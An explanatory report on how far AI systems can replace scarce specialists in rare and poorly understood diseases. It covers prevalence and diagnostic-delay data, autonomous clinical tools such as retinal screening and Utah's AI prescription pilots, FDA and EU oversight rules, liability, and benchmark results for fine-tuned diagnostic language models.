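# How far AI can stand in for scarce clinical expertise in rare or poorly understood diseases

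## Which expertise is missing, and what would it mean for AI to replace it?

In Europe, a disease counts as rare if it affects fewer than 1 person in 2,000. Doctors recognise thousands of rare diseases. Most have a genetic cause, many begin in childhood, and a family doctor may see a particular one once in a career or never. Patients therefore depend on specialists with training and experience in the disease or the group it belongs to, and these specialists are scarce nearly everywhere. Since about 2023, a growing number of research groups have tested whether artificial intelligence can supply some of the missing knowledge. Many of their systems use a large language model (LLM), an AI model that has learned to read and write ordinary language from very large amounts of text. Given a description of a patient, an LLM can propose diseases that would explain it. Whether this replaces the specialist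 depends on what the specialist did and on whether anyone remains who could spot a wrong answer.

### How many diseases, how many patients

Published counts of rare diseases run from about 6,500 to more than 10,000, mostly because people count different things. Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues (2026), who work for Orphanet, the European reference database, count 6,527 as of July 2025 in *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition*. Including the disease subtypes and broad groups that Orphanet also lists brings the total to 9,784. PAHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly concludes*, an official account of the 2025 meeting of the world's health ministries, gives "more than 7000". Totals above 10,000, such as the one in *Rare disease facts*, a leaflet from NORD, the main US patient organisation, tend to come from merging databases that divide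 diseases at different levels. A catalogue built around genes may list one clinical disease several times because several genes can cause it. The 6,527 figure is the closest to the number of diseases a clinician has to tell apart at the bedside, though a laboratory matching patients to gene-specific drugs may need diseases divided by gene.

*Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases* (Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) gives the most careful estimate of how many people have a rare disease. It adds up published prevalence figures and arrives at 3.5–5.9% of the world's population, or 263–446 million people at any one time. This is probably too low, because usable figures existed for only two-thirds of the eligible diseases and the sum leaves out rare cancers, infections and poisonings. Orphanet's newer range, which Lucano and colleagues cite, is 329–624 million. Nguengang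 Wakap and colleagues traced an older claim, still in circulation, that rare diseases affect 6–8% of people to a 1989 American report that gave no supporting analysis. Legal thresholds also differ. The United States counts any condition affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans as rare, which was 86 per 100,000 people when Congress passed the law in 1983, while the European threshold is 50 per 100,000.

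For AI, the distribution of patients across diseases matters more than the total number of patients. In the same analysis, about 85% of the diseases were ultra-rare, affecting fewer than 1 person in a million, and 149 diseases accounted for roughly 80% of the patients. For 2,496 diseases, the literature contained only individual case reports, covering 85,680 patients, or about 34 per disease. An AI system that worked only for the 390 most prevalent diseases would therefore cover more than 98% of the patients in that analysis but only about a tenth of the diseases.

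Estimates of the share of rare diseases that are genetic differ because they count diseases differently. Orphanet puts it at 72%, counting every disease with a known gene or a clear family pattern. The European Commission's *Rare diseases* page gives around 80%. An earlier analysis found 39%, because it required a single known gene and, according to Nguengang Wakap and colleagues, inflated the denominator by including disease groups and subtypes.

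### The wait for a diagnosis

The figure most often cited in articles about rare disease, five years to a diagnosis, is a mean. Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024), in *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, surveyed 6,507 diagnosed patients, or their relatives, in 41 European countries. The average time from first symptom to confirmed diagnosis was 4.7 years, but the median was about nine months. The mean is higher because a quarter of patients waited five years or more, some of them for decades. People who fell ill between the ages of 10 and 19 waited 10.4 years on average, while those who fell ill after 50 waited about seven months.

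Patients reached a doctor after about five months, and the remaining 4.3 years of the delay passed inside the health system. About 22% consulted eight or more professionals, and 73% reported a misdiagnosis, which in this survey also includes symptoms that doctors ignored or attributed to psychological causes.

Other sources give different average delays. *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region*, which covers 7,909 patients in southern Italy, found a mean of 3.4 years. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites four to eight years, and *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites 6.2. The averages differ partly because of who was surveyed. Faye and colleagues recruited through patient organisations and social media, which may attract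 people with bad experiences. The share of patients who waited more than a year varies less, at 48% in the European survey and 46% in Campania. Both studies omit people who never got a diagnosis. According to Lucano and colleagues, expert centres estimate that up to half of all people with a rare disease remain undiagnosed after a full investigation.

### Who is missing

Clinical geneticists are the easiest rare-disease specialists to count. *A Capacity Audit of Medical Geneticists and Genetic Counsellors in South Africa* (Gomes, Gomes and colleagues, 2024) found 13 practising in South Africa, an upper-middle-income country of 61 million people. That is about 0.02 per 100,000 people, a tenth of the government's target. Training a new geneticist takes at least 13 years, including medical school. The audit also found 28 practising genetic counsellors, who explain risks and support families.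 Poorer countries can have no geneticists at all. *Knowledge, attitudes, and practices of primary healthcare practitioners*, a review of genetics in low- and middle-income countries, lists Ethiopia as having neither geneticists nor genetic counsellors.

Rich countries have perhaps twenty times South Africa's density of medical geneticists and still report a shortage. According to *American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics ACT Sheets*, a paper on newborn screening, US states averaged 0.4 medical geneticists per 100,000 people in 2019, and Wyoming had none. The Italian region of Emilia-Romagna has 0.54 full-time posts per 100,000. *Clinical genetic services in the Emilia-Romagna region, Italy* compares that with an estimated need of 0.3, which both places would exceed, but adds that there is no agreement on the right ratio. A state like Wyoming can also have a shortage even if the national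 average is adequate. The US supply may also shrink. When the NCC, which coordinates the country's regional genetics networks, surveyed about 490 practising clinical geneticists in 2019, 24% planned to retire within ten years and 34% planned to cut their hours.

The gap is larger than counts of geneticists suggest, because more than a quarter of rare diseases are not classed as genetic. Patients with these diseases need a specialist, such as a neurologist or immunologist, who knows the condition. For a disease with 34 published patients, only one research team may have real experience of it. Governments are moving slowly to address the gap. WHO's *Global action plan on rare diseases* (2026) sets a timetable for member states to consider a ten-year plan in May 2028.

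### What the specialist does

Amina, an invented patient, is four and lives in a town with one general paediatrician and no geneticist. She has had seizures since infancy, two medicines have failed to stop them, and she walks unsteadily on some mornings.

Somebody first has to suspect a rare disease. Epilepsy is common, and most children with it never need a geneticist. In Amina's case, the clue is the combination of symptoms, and above all her mother's remark that she is better after breakfast. In a busy clinic, the paediatrician may not hear that remark or may see no reason to write it down.

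A specialist would then record her phenotype, meaning her observable features (symptoms, signs, and laboratory and imaging findings). Many specialists use the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary arranged from general terms to specific ones. Software can use these terms to compare a patient with descriptions of diseases. Recording a phenotype takes skill. The specialist measures Amina's head because some of the candidate diseases slow its growth, and notes which signs she does not have because an absent sign can rule a disease out.

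The next step is the differential diagnosis, a ranked list of diseases that could explain the findings. Glucose transporter type 1 deficiency, in which too little sugar passes from the blood into the brain, ranks near the top. A group of disorders in which the body cannot burn fat properly, so blood sugar falls dangerously overnight, ranks lower. Either could cause seizures before breakfast. The treatment for the transporter deficiency is a very high-fat diet, which could kill a child who cannot burn fat properly.

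So the order of tests matters. Measuring blood sugar during an attack is cheap and helps to separate the two. The specialist also orders sequencing, which reads the patient's DNA. Exome sequencing covers the 1–2% that carries instructions for making proteins, and genome sequencing covers nearly all of it. Both find many variants, places where Amina's DNA differs from a reference sequence, and nearly all are harmless. Nguyen and colleagues note that a typical report can still contain hundreds of candidates, which someone has to weigh against the phenotype and thousands of possible diseases. One of Amina's variants lies in the gene for the sugar transporter, but no one has reported it before. The laboratory calls it a variant of uncertain significance, which means that geneticists cannot yet class it as harmful or harmless. If neither parent carries it, they will suspect it more strongly.

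A confirmatory test can establish or refute the diagnosis, regardless of whether a person or an AI proposed it. Here the test is a lumbar puncture, which confirms the disease if sugar is low in the spinal fluid but normal in the blood. The specialist then starts the diet, which gives the brain a different fuel, and watches for kidney stones and poor growth. The specialist also tells the parents how likely a second child is to have the disease, and must be willing to doubt the diagnosis if the seizures continue.

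Some of these steps require physical work and equipment, so an LLM cannot make up for a missing laboratory. Others need less expertise than one might think. *Clinical genetic services in the Emilia-Romagna region, Italy* reserves the medical examination, complex cases and diagnosis for geneticists, and argues that other professionals can do most of the rest. The scarce expertise is the judgement needed to suspect a rare disease, rank the possible diagnoses, choose a test, interpret the variant, and recognise when to abandon a line of investigation.

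### Common, rare and poorly understood problems

Amina's disease is rare but well described. Few doctors have seen it, but the gene, the test and the treatment are all in the medical literature, and a specialist somewhere could look at her file and say whether an AI system had got it right. That knowledge has not reached her town, and a model trained on the literature might plausibly close this kind of gap.

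Common, standardised problems are easier for AI. For example, autonomous systems already screen people with diabetes for eye damage. They answer the same question about the same kind of photograph each time, with agreed grades for the answer and huge numbers of past examples to learn from and test against.

When a disease is poorly characterised, researchers have not established its cause, its course, what distinguishes it from other diseases, or a test to diagnose it. An AI system therefore has no settled expert answer to retrieve, and nobody can mark its output right or wrong. Such a disease need not be rare. Chronic fatigue syndrome, for example, affects millions of people, and its cause is still disputed.

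Rare diseases don't divide sharply into "well described" and "poorly characterised". Orphanet lists a disease once the literature describes a clear clinical picture in two unrelated people, or in two members of one family if the genetic cause is plain. A disease with two published patients therefore has a name, a code and perhaps a known genetic cause, but no one can tell parents how it will affect their child at forty. About 3% of Orphanet's entries have had no new publication in 25 years.

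A case can also go unsolved because clinicians overlooked the diagnosis. Spichak (2026), in *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases*, reports that researchers at Boston Children's Hospital ran an OpenAI reasoning model over 376 cases that clinicians had failed to solve, which led to 18 diagnoses. At least part of what those families had lacked was a clinician with time to review the case again.

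### Assisting, substituting and acting alone

The Boston project uses AI to help specialists. The model proposes a variant and sets out its reasoning, and geneticists then run tests to confirm or reject it. ThinkRare, an algorithm at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario that Spichak also describes, only identifies children who may have a rare disease. It scans health records and flags children for referral, and it has led to 21 new diagnoses. In both hospitals, a person able to recognise an error reviews the software's output before it affects a patient's care. The tools save specialists' time. Catherine Brownstein, who leads the Boston genetics work, says there are "simply not enough geneticists in this world" to investigate every case thoroughly.

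The situation is different when AI helps a generalist who has no specialist to ask. Suppose Amina's paediatrician enters her notes into an LLM, which ranks the transporter deficiency first and a fat-burning disorder third. The paediatrician reads the answer and signs the orders, but if she has never heard of either disease, she may be unable to recognise an error, and her review is then only a formality. She can still check the answer against the blood sugar measurement and, if the nearest hospital can do one, a lumbar puncture. A good confirmatory test can replace part of the specialist's checking, but she would have no such test for a poorly characterised disease.

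Finally, AI can act autonomously, with its output taking effect without a clinician reviewing the case first. The same is largely true when parents change a child's diet because a chatbot recommended it, whatever the chatbot's makers intended. For Amina, this would mean starting the high-fat diet on the software's recommendation alone.

These differences affect how to interpret Recall@k, the usual measure of accuracy, which is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among a system's first *k* suggestions. Nguyen and colleagues pool results for Recall@1, which counts only the top suggestion. Chen and colleagues mainly report Recall@5, reasoning that a clinician can review a list of five. If a system ranked Amina's disease fourth, it would succeed on Recall@5 and fail on Recall@1. A geneticist could use that list, but Amina's paediatrician would have to choose among five unfamiliar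 names, and making that choice was much of the expertise the paediatrician lacked. If a system acts alone, only its first answer matters, and even Recall@1 counts a harmless miss and the fatal diet as the same error.

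## Where does AI already act without a clinician?

AI systems that act without a clinician do narrow jobs, usually for common conditions. Four American examples are software that screens photographs of the eye, a chatbot that renews prescriptions, an app that prescribes for acne, and a program that adjusts insulin doses. Only the eye-screening software has a long record, and clinicians still do more in the other three than headlines suggest.

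### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, long before the patient notices anything. Doctors therefore recommend regular eye examinations, but many people with diabetes miss them. LumineticsCore, originally called IDx-DR, lets a primary care clinic do the screening. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software refers the patient to an eye specialist if it finds more than mild disease, or recommends another test in 12 months if it doesn't. If it can't read the photographs, it prompts staff to take new ones. No specialist looks at the images before the patient gets the result.

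*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial that got the software onto the market. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and compared the software with expert graders who had more detailed images. The software detected 87.2% of the people with more than mild diabetic retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. About one in eight people who needed a referral would have gone home without one. That would be hard to defend if these patients would otherwise have seen an ophthalmologist, but many of them would not have been examined at all.

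The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the software in April 2018 for adults aged 22 and over with no earlier diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. The authorisation excludes pregnant women and anyone with lasting vision loss, floaters or previous laser treatment, who need to see a specialist whatever the photographs show.

In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to an AI examination during a diabetes appointment or to the usual referral. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had been examined, compared with 22% of the referral group. Autonomous retinal screening has had its own American billing code since 2021, and two competing systems, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, also have FDA clearance. But adoption started slowly. In *Characterizing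 the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, Wu and colleagues (2023) found only 15,097 claims under that code up to mid-2023, in a country where more than 30 million people have diabetes.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Doctronic, an AI company with its own telehealth doctors, began renewing prescriptions in Utah in January 2026. Ordinarily only a licensed professional may do this, but Utah's AI office can suspend particular rules for a company that wants to test a product. Doctronic's terms are in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed despite the word "Draft" in its title.

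The patient proves who they are and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. The patient then answers questions about what the medicine is for, whether it is working, what else they take, and any side effects, new illnesses or allergies. If the answers fit the system's guidelines, it renews the prescription unchanged for 30, 60 or 90 days. The original list of 192 drugs includes antidepressants, contraceptives, heart medicines and several blood thinners.

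Doctronic may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The company told Fierce Healthcare that it had also left out all injectables (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). The system must pass a case to a doctor if the pharmacy database shows a different dose, if the patient's answers conflict, or if the case is complicated. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. According to Medical Economics (2026), patients whose requests the AI does not clear can have a free video visit.

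The agreement reduces doctors' review in stages. Doctors check renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach the pharmacy, renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they reach it, and then a monthly sample of 5–10%. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. Reaching that threshold in all nine classes on the state's list would take much longer.

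Doctronic, the best-known example of an AI that prescribes alone, was not yet autonomous around August 2026, about seven months after launch. It was still in the first stage, in which a doctor saw every case first. In the latest confirmation of this, Fierce Healthcare quotes co-founder Matt Pavelle as saying that there were still "doctors in the loop". A month earlier, the company had told AP that it expected to move to fully automated refills soon, but it is unclear whether it did so in the autumn. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests it received from January to September. If the threshold is 250 completed renewals per class, at most two classes could have reached it by then.

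In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the main figures. Doctronic recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious. The company prefers to quote 97% agreement, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors accepted it.

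It's unclear how 72% fits with fewer than 600 completed renewals out of 2,317. Many requests may have ended before the clinical questions, for example because the drug was not on the list. Most people who asked for a refill did not get one from the AI. Nonalgorithmic also reports 13 renewals that raised safety concerns and on which both reviewing doctors disagreed with the system. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, the rate was a little over 2%.

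All the agreement figures have a further weakness: the doctors judged each renewal on the information the chatbot had gathered, so they could easily miss a question it should have asked. Jaiswal and colleagues raised a related problem in JAMA Internal Medicine in August. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, public documents do not show that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, need blood tests for safe use. The system asks patients whether they have had the tests, which is a much weaker check than reading the results.

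Utah responds that ordinary refills get less scrutiny than people imagine. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce notes that covering doctors often approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and that emergency doctors regularly prescribe without a full record. The comparison seems fair, but the department also concedes that there is little national data on how carefully doctors review renewals, so nobody can yet say whether Doctronic does better or worse than the practice it would replace.

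### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because the doctor has to check for side effects and new interactions and judge whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) quotes the board's chair, Alan Smith, as fearing at a March meeting that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths". Speaking for himself, he later told AP that blood thinners, for example, become dangerous if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last visit.

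The state refused the next day. Officials wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every refill, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that they could change or cancel it at any time, and they invited the board to examine the data. Doctronic's Pavelle made a similar case, citing defined safeguards and doctors' oversight in the first phase, according to UPR's *These health officials want Utah to suspend its AI prescription program* (2026). His co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, had gone further in January, calling the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor" in remarks that Becker's Hospital Review repeats.

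The reply addressed the board's current worry but mostly did not address its worry about the future, because the pilot aims to remove the safeguard of reviewing every refill. But the board got some of what it wanted. The state has since taken several drugs off the list, including one for irregular heartbeats, set up a joint working group with the board, and recruited ten volunteer clinicians to review the company's results.

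### Prescribing for acne

Nolla Health's pilot, which Utah announced in October 2026, goes further than Doctronic's because the AI examines the patient and chooses the treatment. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes an app that costs $4.99 a month. The user scans their face and fills in a medical history. The software identifies the acne, scores its severity, and recommends one of eight approved drugs.

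The pilot runs for a year and covers only mild-to-moderate acne. Patients apply all eight drugs to the skin, and Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says the side effects are limited to local irritation or dryness. Doctors review the first 100 prescriptions before the pharmacy receives them. For the next 400 patients, the AI sends prescriptions directly to the pharmacy, and a doctor reviews them afterwards in weekly batches. After that, a doctor reviews at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

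Nolla has no results yet, so the case for it rests on its design. If the app picks the wrong acne drug, the patient will probably notice sore skin and stop using the drug. But if the app mistakes another disease for acne, the choice of mild drugs only partly protects the patient, who may lose weeks on a treatment that cannot work.

Utah is extending the approach to other tasks. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) mentions physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (Reason, 2026) describes an earlier agreement with Legion Health, which uses AI for refills of lower-risk psychiatric drugs.

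### Adjusting insulin

UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin between appointments. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, infers how it probably works from the public file and the company's patents. A clinician first enters the patient's glucose targets, dosing rules and safety limits. An LLM then talks to the patient and collects glucose readings, meals, symptoms and missed doses. Separate software with fixed rules uses this information to calculate the next dose, and the LLM tells the patient the result. If the case falls outside the limits, the system refers it back to the clinician.

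The LLM therefore never sets the insulin dose, but it can still cause harm by getting the facts wrong. If a patient says "seventy" and the system records 170, the fixed rules will calculate a dangerous dose even if they work correctly. Innolitics makes the same general point, that the main risk is the model extracting or passing on the wrong facts.

UpDoc's FDA application contained no clinical testing and relied instead on laboratory and software tests and on the product's similarity to an older insulin calculator. The best clinical evidence comes from a small Stanford trial of a voice assistant that was a forerunner of the product. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management Among Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Nayak et al., 2023) reports the trial, which followed 32 adults for eight weeks. Patients with the assistant reached a suitable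 dose in a median of 15 days, while the median patient in the comparison group had not reached one by the end of the trial.

Sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorised a device that uses generative AI. McGuireWoods, a law firm, repeats the company's description of UpDoc as the first cleared software device with patient-facing LLMs. But an FDA spokesperson told AP in July that the agency had authorised no AI chatbots, and MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. They may be describing the same product differently, since the FDA's file lists UpDoc as a drug-dose calculator and the chatbot is how patients enter their data. It is also debatable whether UpDoc counts as autonomous, because a clinician decides in advance which doses are possible for each patient but doesn't have to review each new dose.

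### What makes a task suitable

All four tasks are common, so their developers had plenty of past cases to learn from. Each task also has a fixed list of possible outputs. A system that can only renew a prescription or pass it on can be wrong in a limited number of ways, and regulators can consider each of them before launch. The tasks differ more in how bad an error could be and how soon anyone would notice it.

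| | Eye screening | Doctronic | Nolla | UpDoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Possible outputs** | Refer, retest in a year, or retake photographs | Renew unchanged, or pass to a doctor | One of eight skin treatments | A dose within the clinician's limits |
| **Serious but plausible error** | Missed eye disease | Bleeding on a blood thinner that is no longer safe | Weeks lost on a wrong diagnosis | Dangerously low blood sugar |
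| **When the error shows** | Often at the next screening | Days to months | Days to weeks | Often within hours |
| **Who takes over** | Eye specialist | Company's telehealth doctor | Reviewing doctor | Prescribing clinician |

The case for letting a system act alone is strongest when its errors are mild and reversible, and Nolla comes closest to that. An insulin overdose can kill, but UpDoc is defensible because a glucose meter quickly shows the effect of a dose and the clinician's limits cap the size of any mistake. A missed case of eye disease takes longer to discover, but the disease usually progresses slowly and the patient can be screened again a year later. Doctronic's pilot is hard to judge as a whole because its list includes both vitamins and blood thinners, and the board's objection is much stronger for some drugs than for others.

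Safety testing also needs large numbers. If doctors review 250 decisions and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by a standard statistical rule (3 divided by 250). The equivalent figure after Nolla's first 100 prescriptions is 3%. Rare harms are even harder to detect. If a refill seriously harms 1 patient in 1,000, there is a 78% chance that no such case will appear among the first 250 patients, and a 29% chance of none among Doctronic's first 1,250. Staged release is good at finding frequent mistakes as long as patients keep coming, but a disease with 34 published patients could not fill even the first stage.

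Exclusions work only if the system can detect that they apply. Nonalgorithmic quotes Jaiswal and colleagues: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." LumineticsCore can detect a blurred photograph, and Doctronic can detect a controlled substance from its name, but Doctronic cannot detect an ulcer that the patient doesn't know about.

The last requirement is a doctor who can take over the case. All four systems can be cautious because a doctor is available to see the patients they turn away, though those patients wait longer. Where there is no such doctor, referring a difficult case only returns the patient to the queue.

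### What the FDA requires

American law exempts some medical software from FDA regulation. The FDA interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information of the kind clinicians normally use, and must give recommendations to a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The revised guidance is somewhat looser than the 2022 version. The FDA now says it will generally not enforce its device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions.

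None of the four systems clearly fits the exemption, because LumineticsCore analyses images and the other three give their results directly to patients. An LLM that suggests rare diseases to a doctor could well qualify, even if the doctor knows nothing about those diseases. The exemption depends on the software's intended user and on what it lets that user review. Nobody checks whether Amina's paediatrician could find a mistake in the reasoning she is shown.

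The FDA has also begun to consider how to regulate systems that do more than advise. Its discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released in August 2026, invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not guidance and changes no rules. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains the FDA paper's central idea, a grid with two axes. One axis measures how independently the software acts, with four levels: giving general information, urging a particular action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other measures how much harm an incorrect output could cause. The more independently a device acts and the more severe the harm it could cause, the more evidence the FDA would expect.

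In the FDA's examples, suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low on the grid, while telling someone how to adjust their long-acting insulin ranks high, even though the software only gives advice. An AI that prescribes antibiotics alone for a confirmed throat infection ranks below one that orders clot-dissolving drugs alone for a stroke. Nolla would presumably rank as very independent but low in consequence, and Doctronic's place would depend on the drug.

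In the FDA's view, an instruction is still an instruction if it comes with "talk to your doctor". Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that software for patients may need stricter controls than software for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise errors. Both points matter for patients with no specialist.

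The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a trial tests one version of a product at one moment, while monitoring can catch later failures. This approach works for refills, where thousands of patients generate data, but it would work poorly wherever cases are few or nobody can tell which outputs were wrong.

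The FDA has not yet intervened in Utah's pilots. Doctronic regards its AI as practising medicine, which states regulate, and its executives would not tell AP whether they had asked for the FDA's permission. Some experts think the company needs that permission. Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's AI office, has said that the state will handle its own part and leave the rest to the FDA.

### Human oversight in the European Union

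The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, classifies most AI that helps diagnose or treat patients as high-risk. Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even against other evidence), override an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires a hospital or clinic using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

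The Act still allows autonomous systems. It requires people to verify individual results only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match. An eye-screening program could probably comply if trained staff monitored its performance and could switch it off. A small clinic using AI for a disease that nobody there understands would have more trouble, because it has no one competent to oversee it.

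These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed removing medical devices from the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules and leaving any equivalent requirements to device law. Until one of these regimes takes effect, European makers of autonomous medical software mainly have to satisfy the existing Medical Device Regulation, which has no equivalent of Article 14.

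### Who is liable for an autonomous error

When a doctor makes a mistake with a refill, the patient can blame a named person with a licence, an employer and an insurer. For autonomous systems, the American Medical Association's policy is that the developer should accept liability for the system's failures and carry insurance for them, because the developer is best placed to prevent those failures. This policy suits LumineticsCore well, since it would make little sense to blame the primary care doctor for a misreading of photographs she never interprets.

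Doctronic has malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. The company's agreement with the Utah Department of Commerce makes it fully responsible for running and monitoring the system and preserves patients' right to sue. But under the agreement, the state will not discipline the doctor named on a prescription if that doctor only lent their name to the AI's decision.

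A patient who wanted to sue could face other obstacles. According to Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues found that Doctronic's terms of service deny any doctor–patient relationship, cap damages and send disputes to individual arbitration. The state also excused the company from the usual duty to keep a medical record and give the patient access to it, which could leave an injured patient short of evidence. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, thinks the contract is unclear about the company's accountability for injuries, TechTarget reports.

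With UpDoc, the dispute would probably instead be over whether the clinician set unsafe limits or the software misheard the patient. Detailed logs could settle it if the patient's lawyers can get them.

European patients will soon have a clearer route to compensation when software harms them. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), software counts as a product, and its maker is liable for harm from a defect even without negligence. The rules cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. The injured person must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, although a court may presume either if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A defect may be harder to prove when medicine barely understands the disease, because there may be no expert witness who can say what the right answer would have been, as one could for an insulin dose.

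## Why are rare and poorly understood diseases harder to hand over?

Rare diseases are harder to hand over to AI because developers have few examples to train it on and few patients on whom to demonstrate safety. Reading retinal photographs and refilling prescriptions, by contrast, involve thousands of similar cases and a short list of possible outputs. Because each rare disease is so uncommon, even an accurate test for it can produce mostly false alarms. Researchers also keep revising what they know about these diseases, and some patients have a disease that nobody has described yet. Better software could ease some of these problems, but others exist because so few people have each disease.

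### Few examples to learn from

Developers often adapt a general LLM by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the task. *Multimodal Integrated Knowledge Transfer to Large Language Models through Preference Optimization* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINT, a system made by fine-tuning a very small LLM with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The data consisted of 6,522 patient descriptions covering about 528 diseases, or roughly 12 patients per disease. A separate model, trained on both text and photographs of patients' faces, ranked the diseases for each patient. Fine-tuning then pushed the LLM towards the ten most likely diseases and away from the ten least likely, so that it could benefit from the photographs without taking any as input.

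The researchers tested MINT on 5,980 synthetic clinical notes based on structured descriptions of patients. The notes covered 72 diseases that were in MINT's training data and 396 that were not. For comparison, the researchers ran the same LLM without fine-tuning, and again with retrieval, in which software looks up relevant disease descriptions and gives them to the LLM.

| Correct disease ranked first | 72 diseases seen in training | 396 unseen diseases |
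|---|---|---|
| **LLM without fine-tuning** | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| **Same LLM with retrieval** | 26.5% | 13.8% |
| **MINT** | 47.6% | 7.0% |

Before fine-tuning, the LLM did better on the unseen diseases than on the other 72, so the unseen ones were not simply harder. Fine-tuning made it worse at them. Of the 396 unseen diseases, 377 never appeared in the training lists, even as wrong answers, so the training steered the LLM towards other diseases. MINT is tiny by current standards, and larger models do better. On the researchers' original test set, an LLM with 405 billion parameters and no fine-tuning included the right disease among its ten suggestions 26% of the time, compared with 5% for the small one. But Wang and colleagues lacked the resources to fine-tune the largest models, so it is unclear how much of their broader knowledge would survive the same training.

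RareSeek-R1 is a larger system trained on far more data. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on 48,852 Chinese hospital records, along with guidelines, published case reports and synthetic cases, and then on 17,477 worked examples of diagnostic reasoning. The hospital records covered 263 diseases, an average of about 186 patients each, so most of the training patients had diseases that a large hospital sees fairly often. RareSeek-R1 ranked the right disease first in 68.4% of 4,306 held-out records from the same institutions, but in only 39.2% of 1,197 cases from RareBench, a public collection.

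The paper's other results suggest that RareSeek-R1 can work outside its own hospitals. It was right in 71.9% of 283 cases at different hospitals in one of the same regional networks. RareBench, where it did worse, gives only the patient's phenotype, without the scans, treatment history and other details in a full record. When Yang and colleagues reduced their own records to phenotype terms, RareSeek-R1's accuracy fell to 19.2%. GPT-5, a general model without this fine-tuning, also did much worse with less information, scoring 57.8% at the outside hospitals and 35.3% on RareBench. The missing detail therefore explains much of RareSeek-R1's drop on RareBench. But its lead over GPT-5 also shrank, from 14 percentage points to 4, which suggests that some of the gain from fine-tuning did not carry over.

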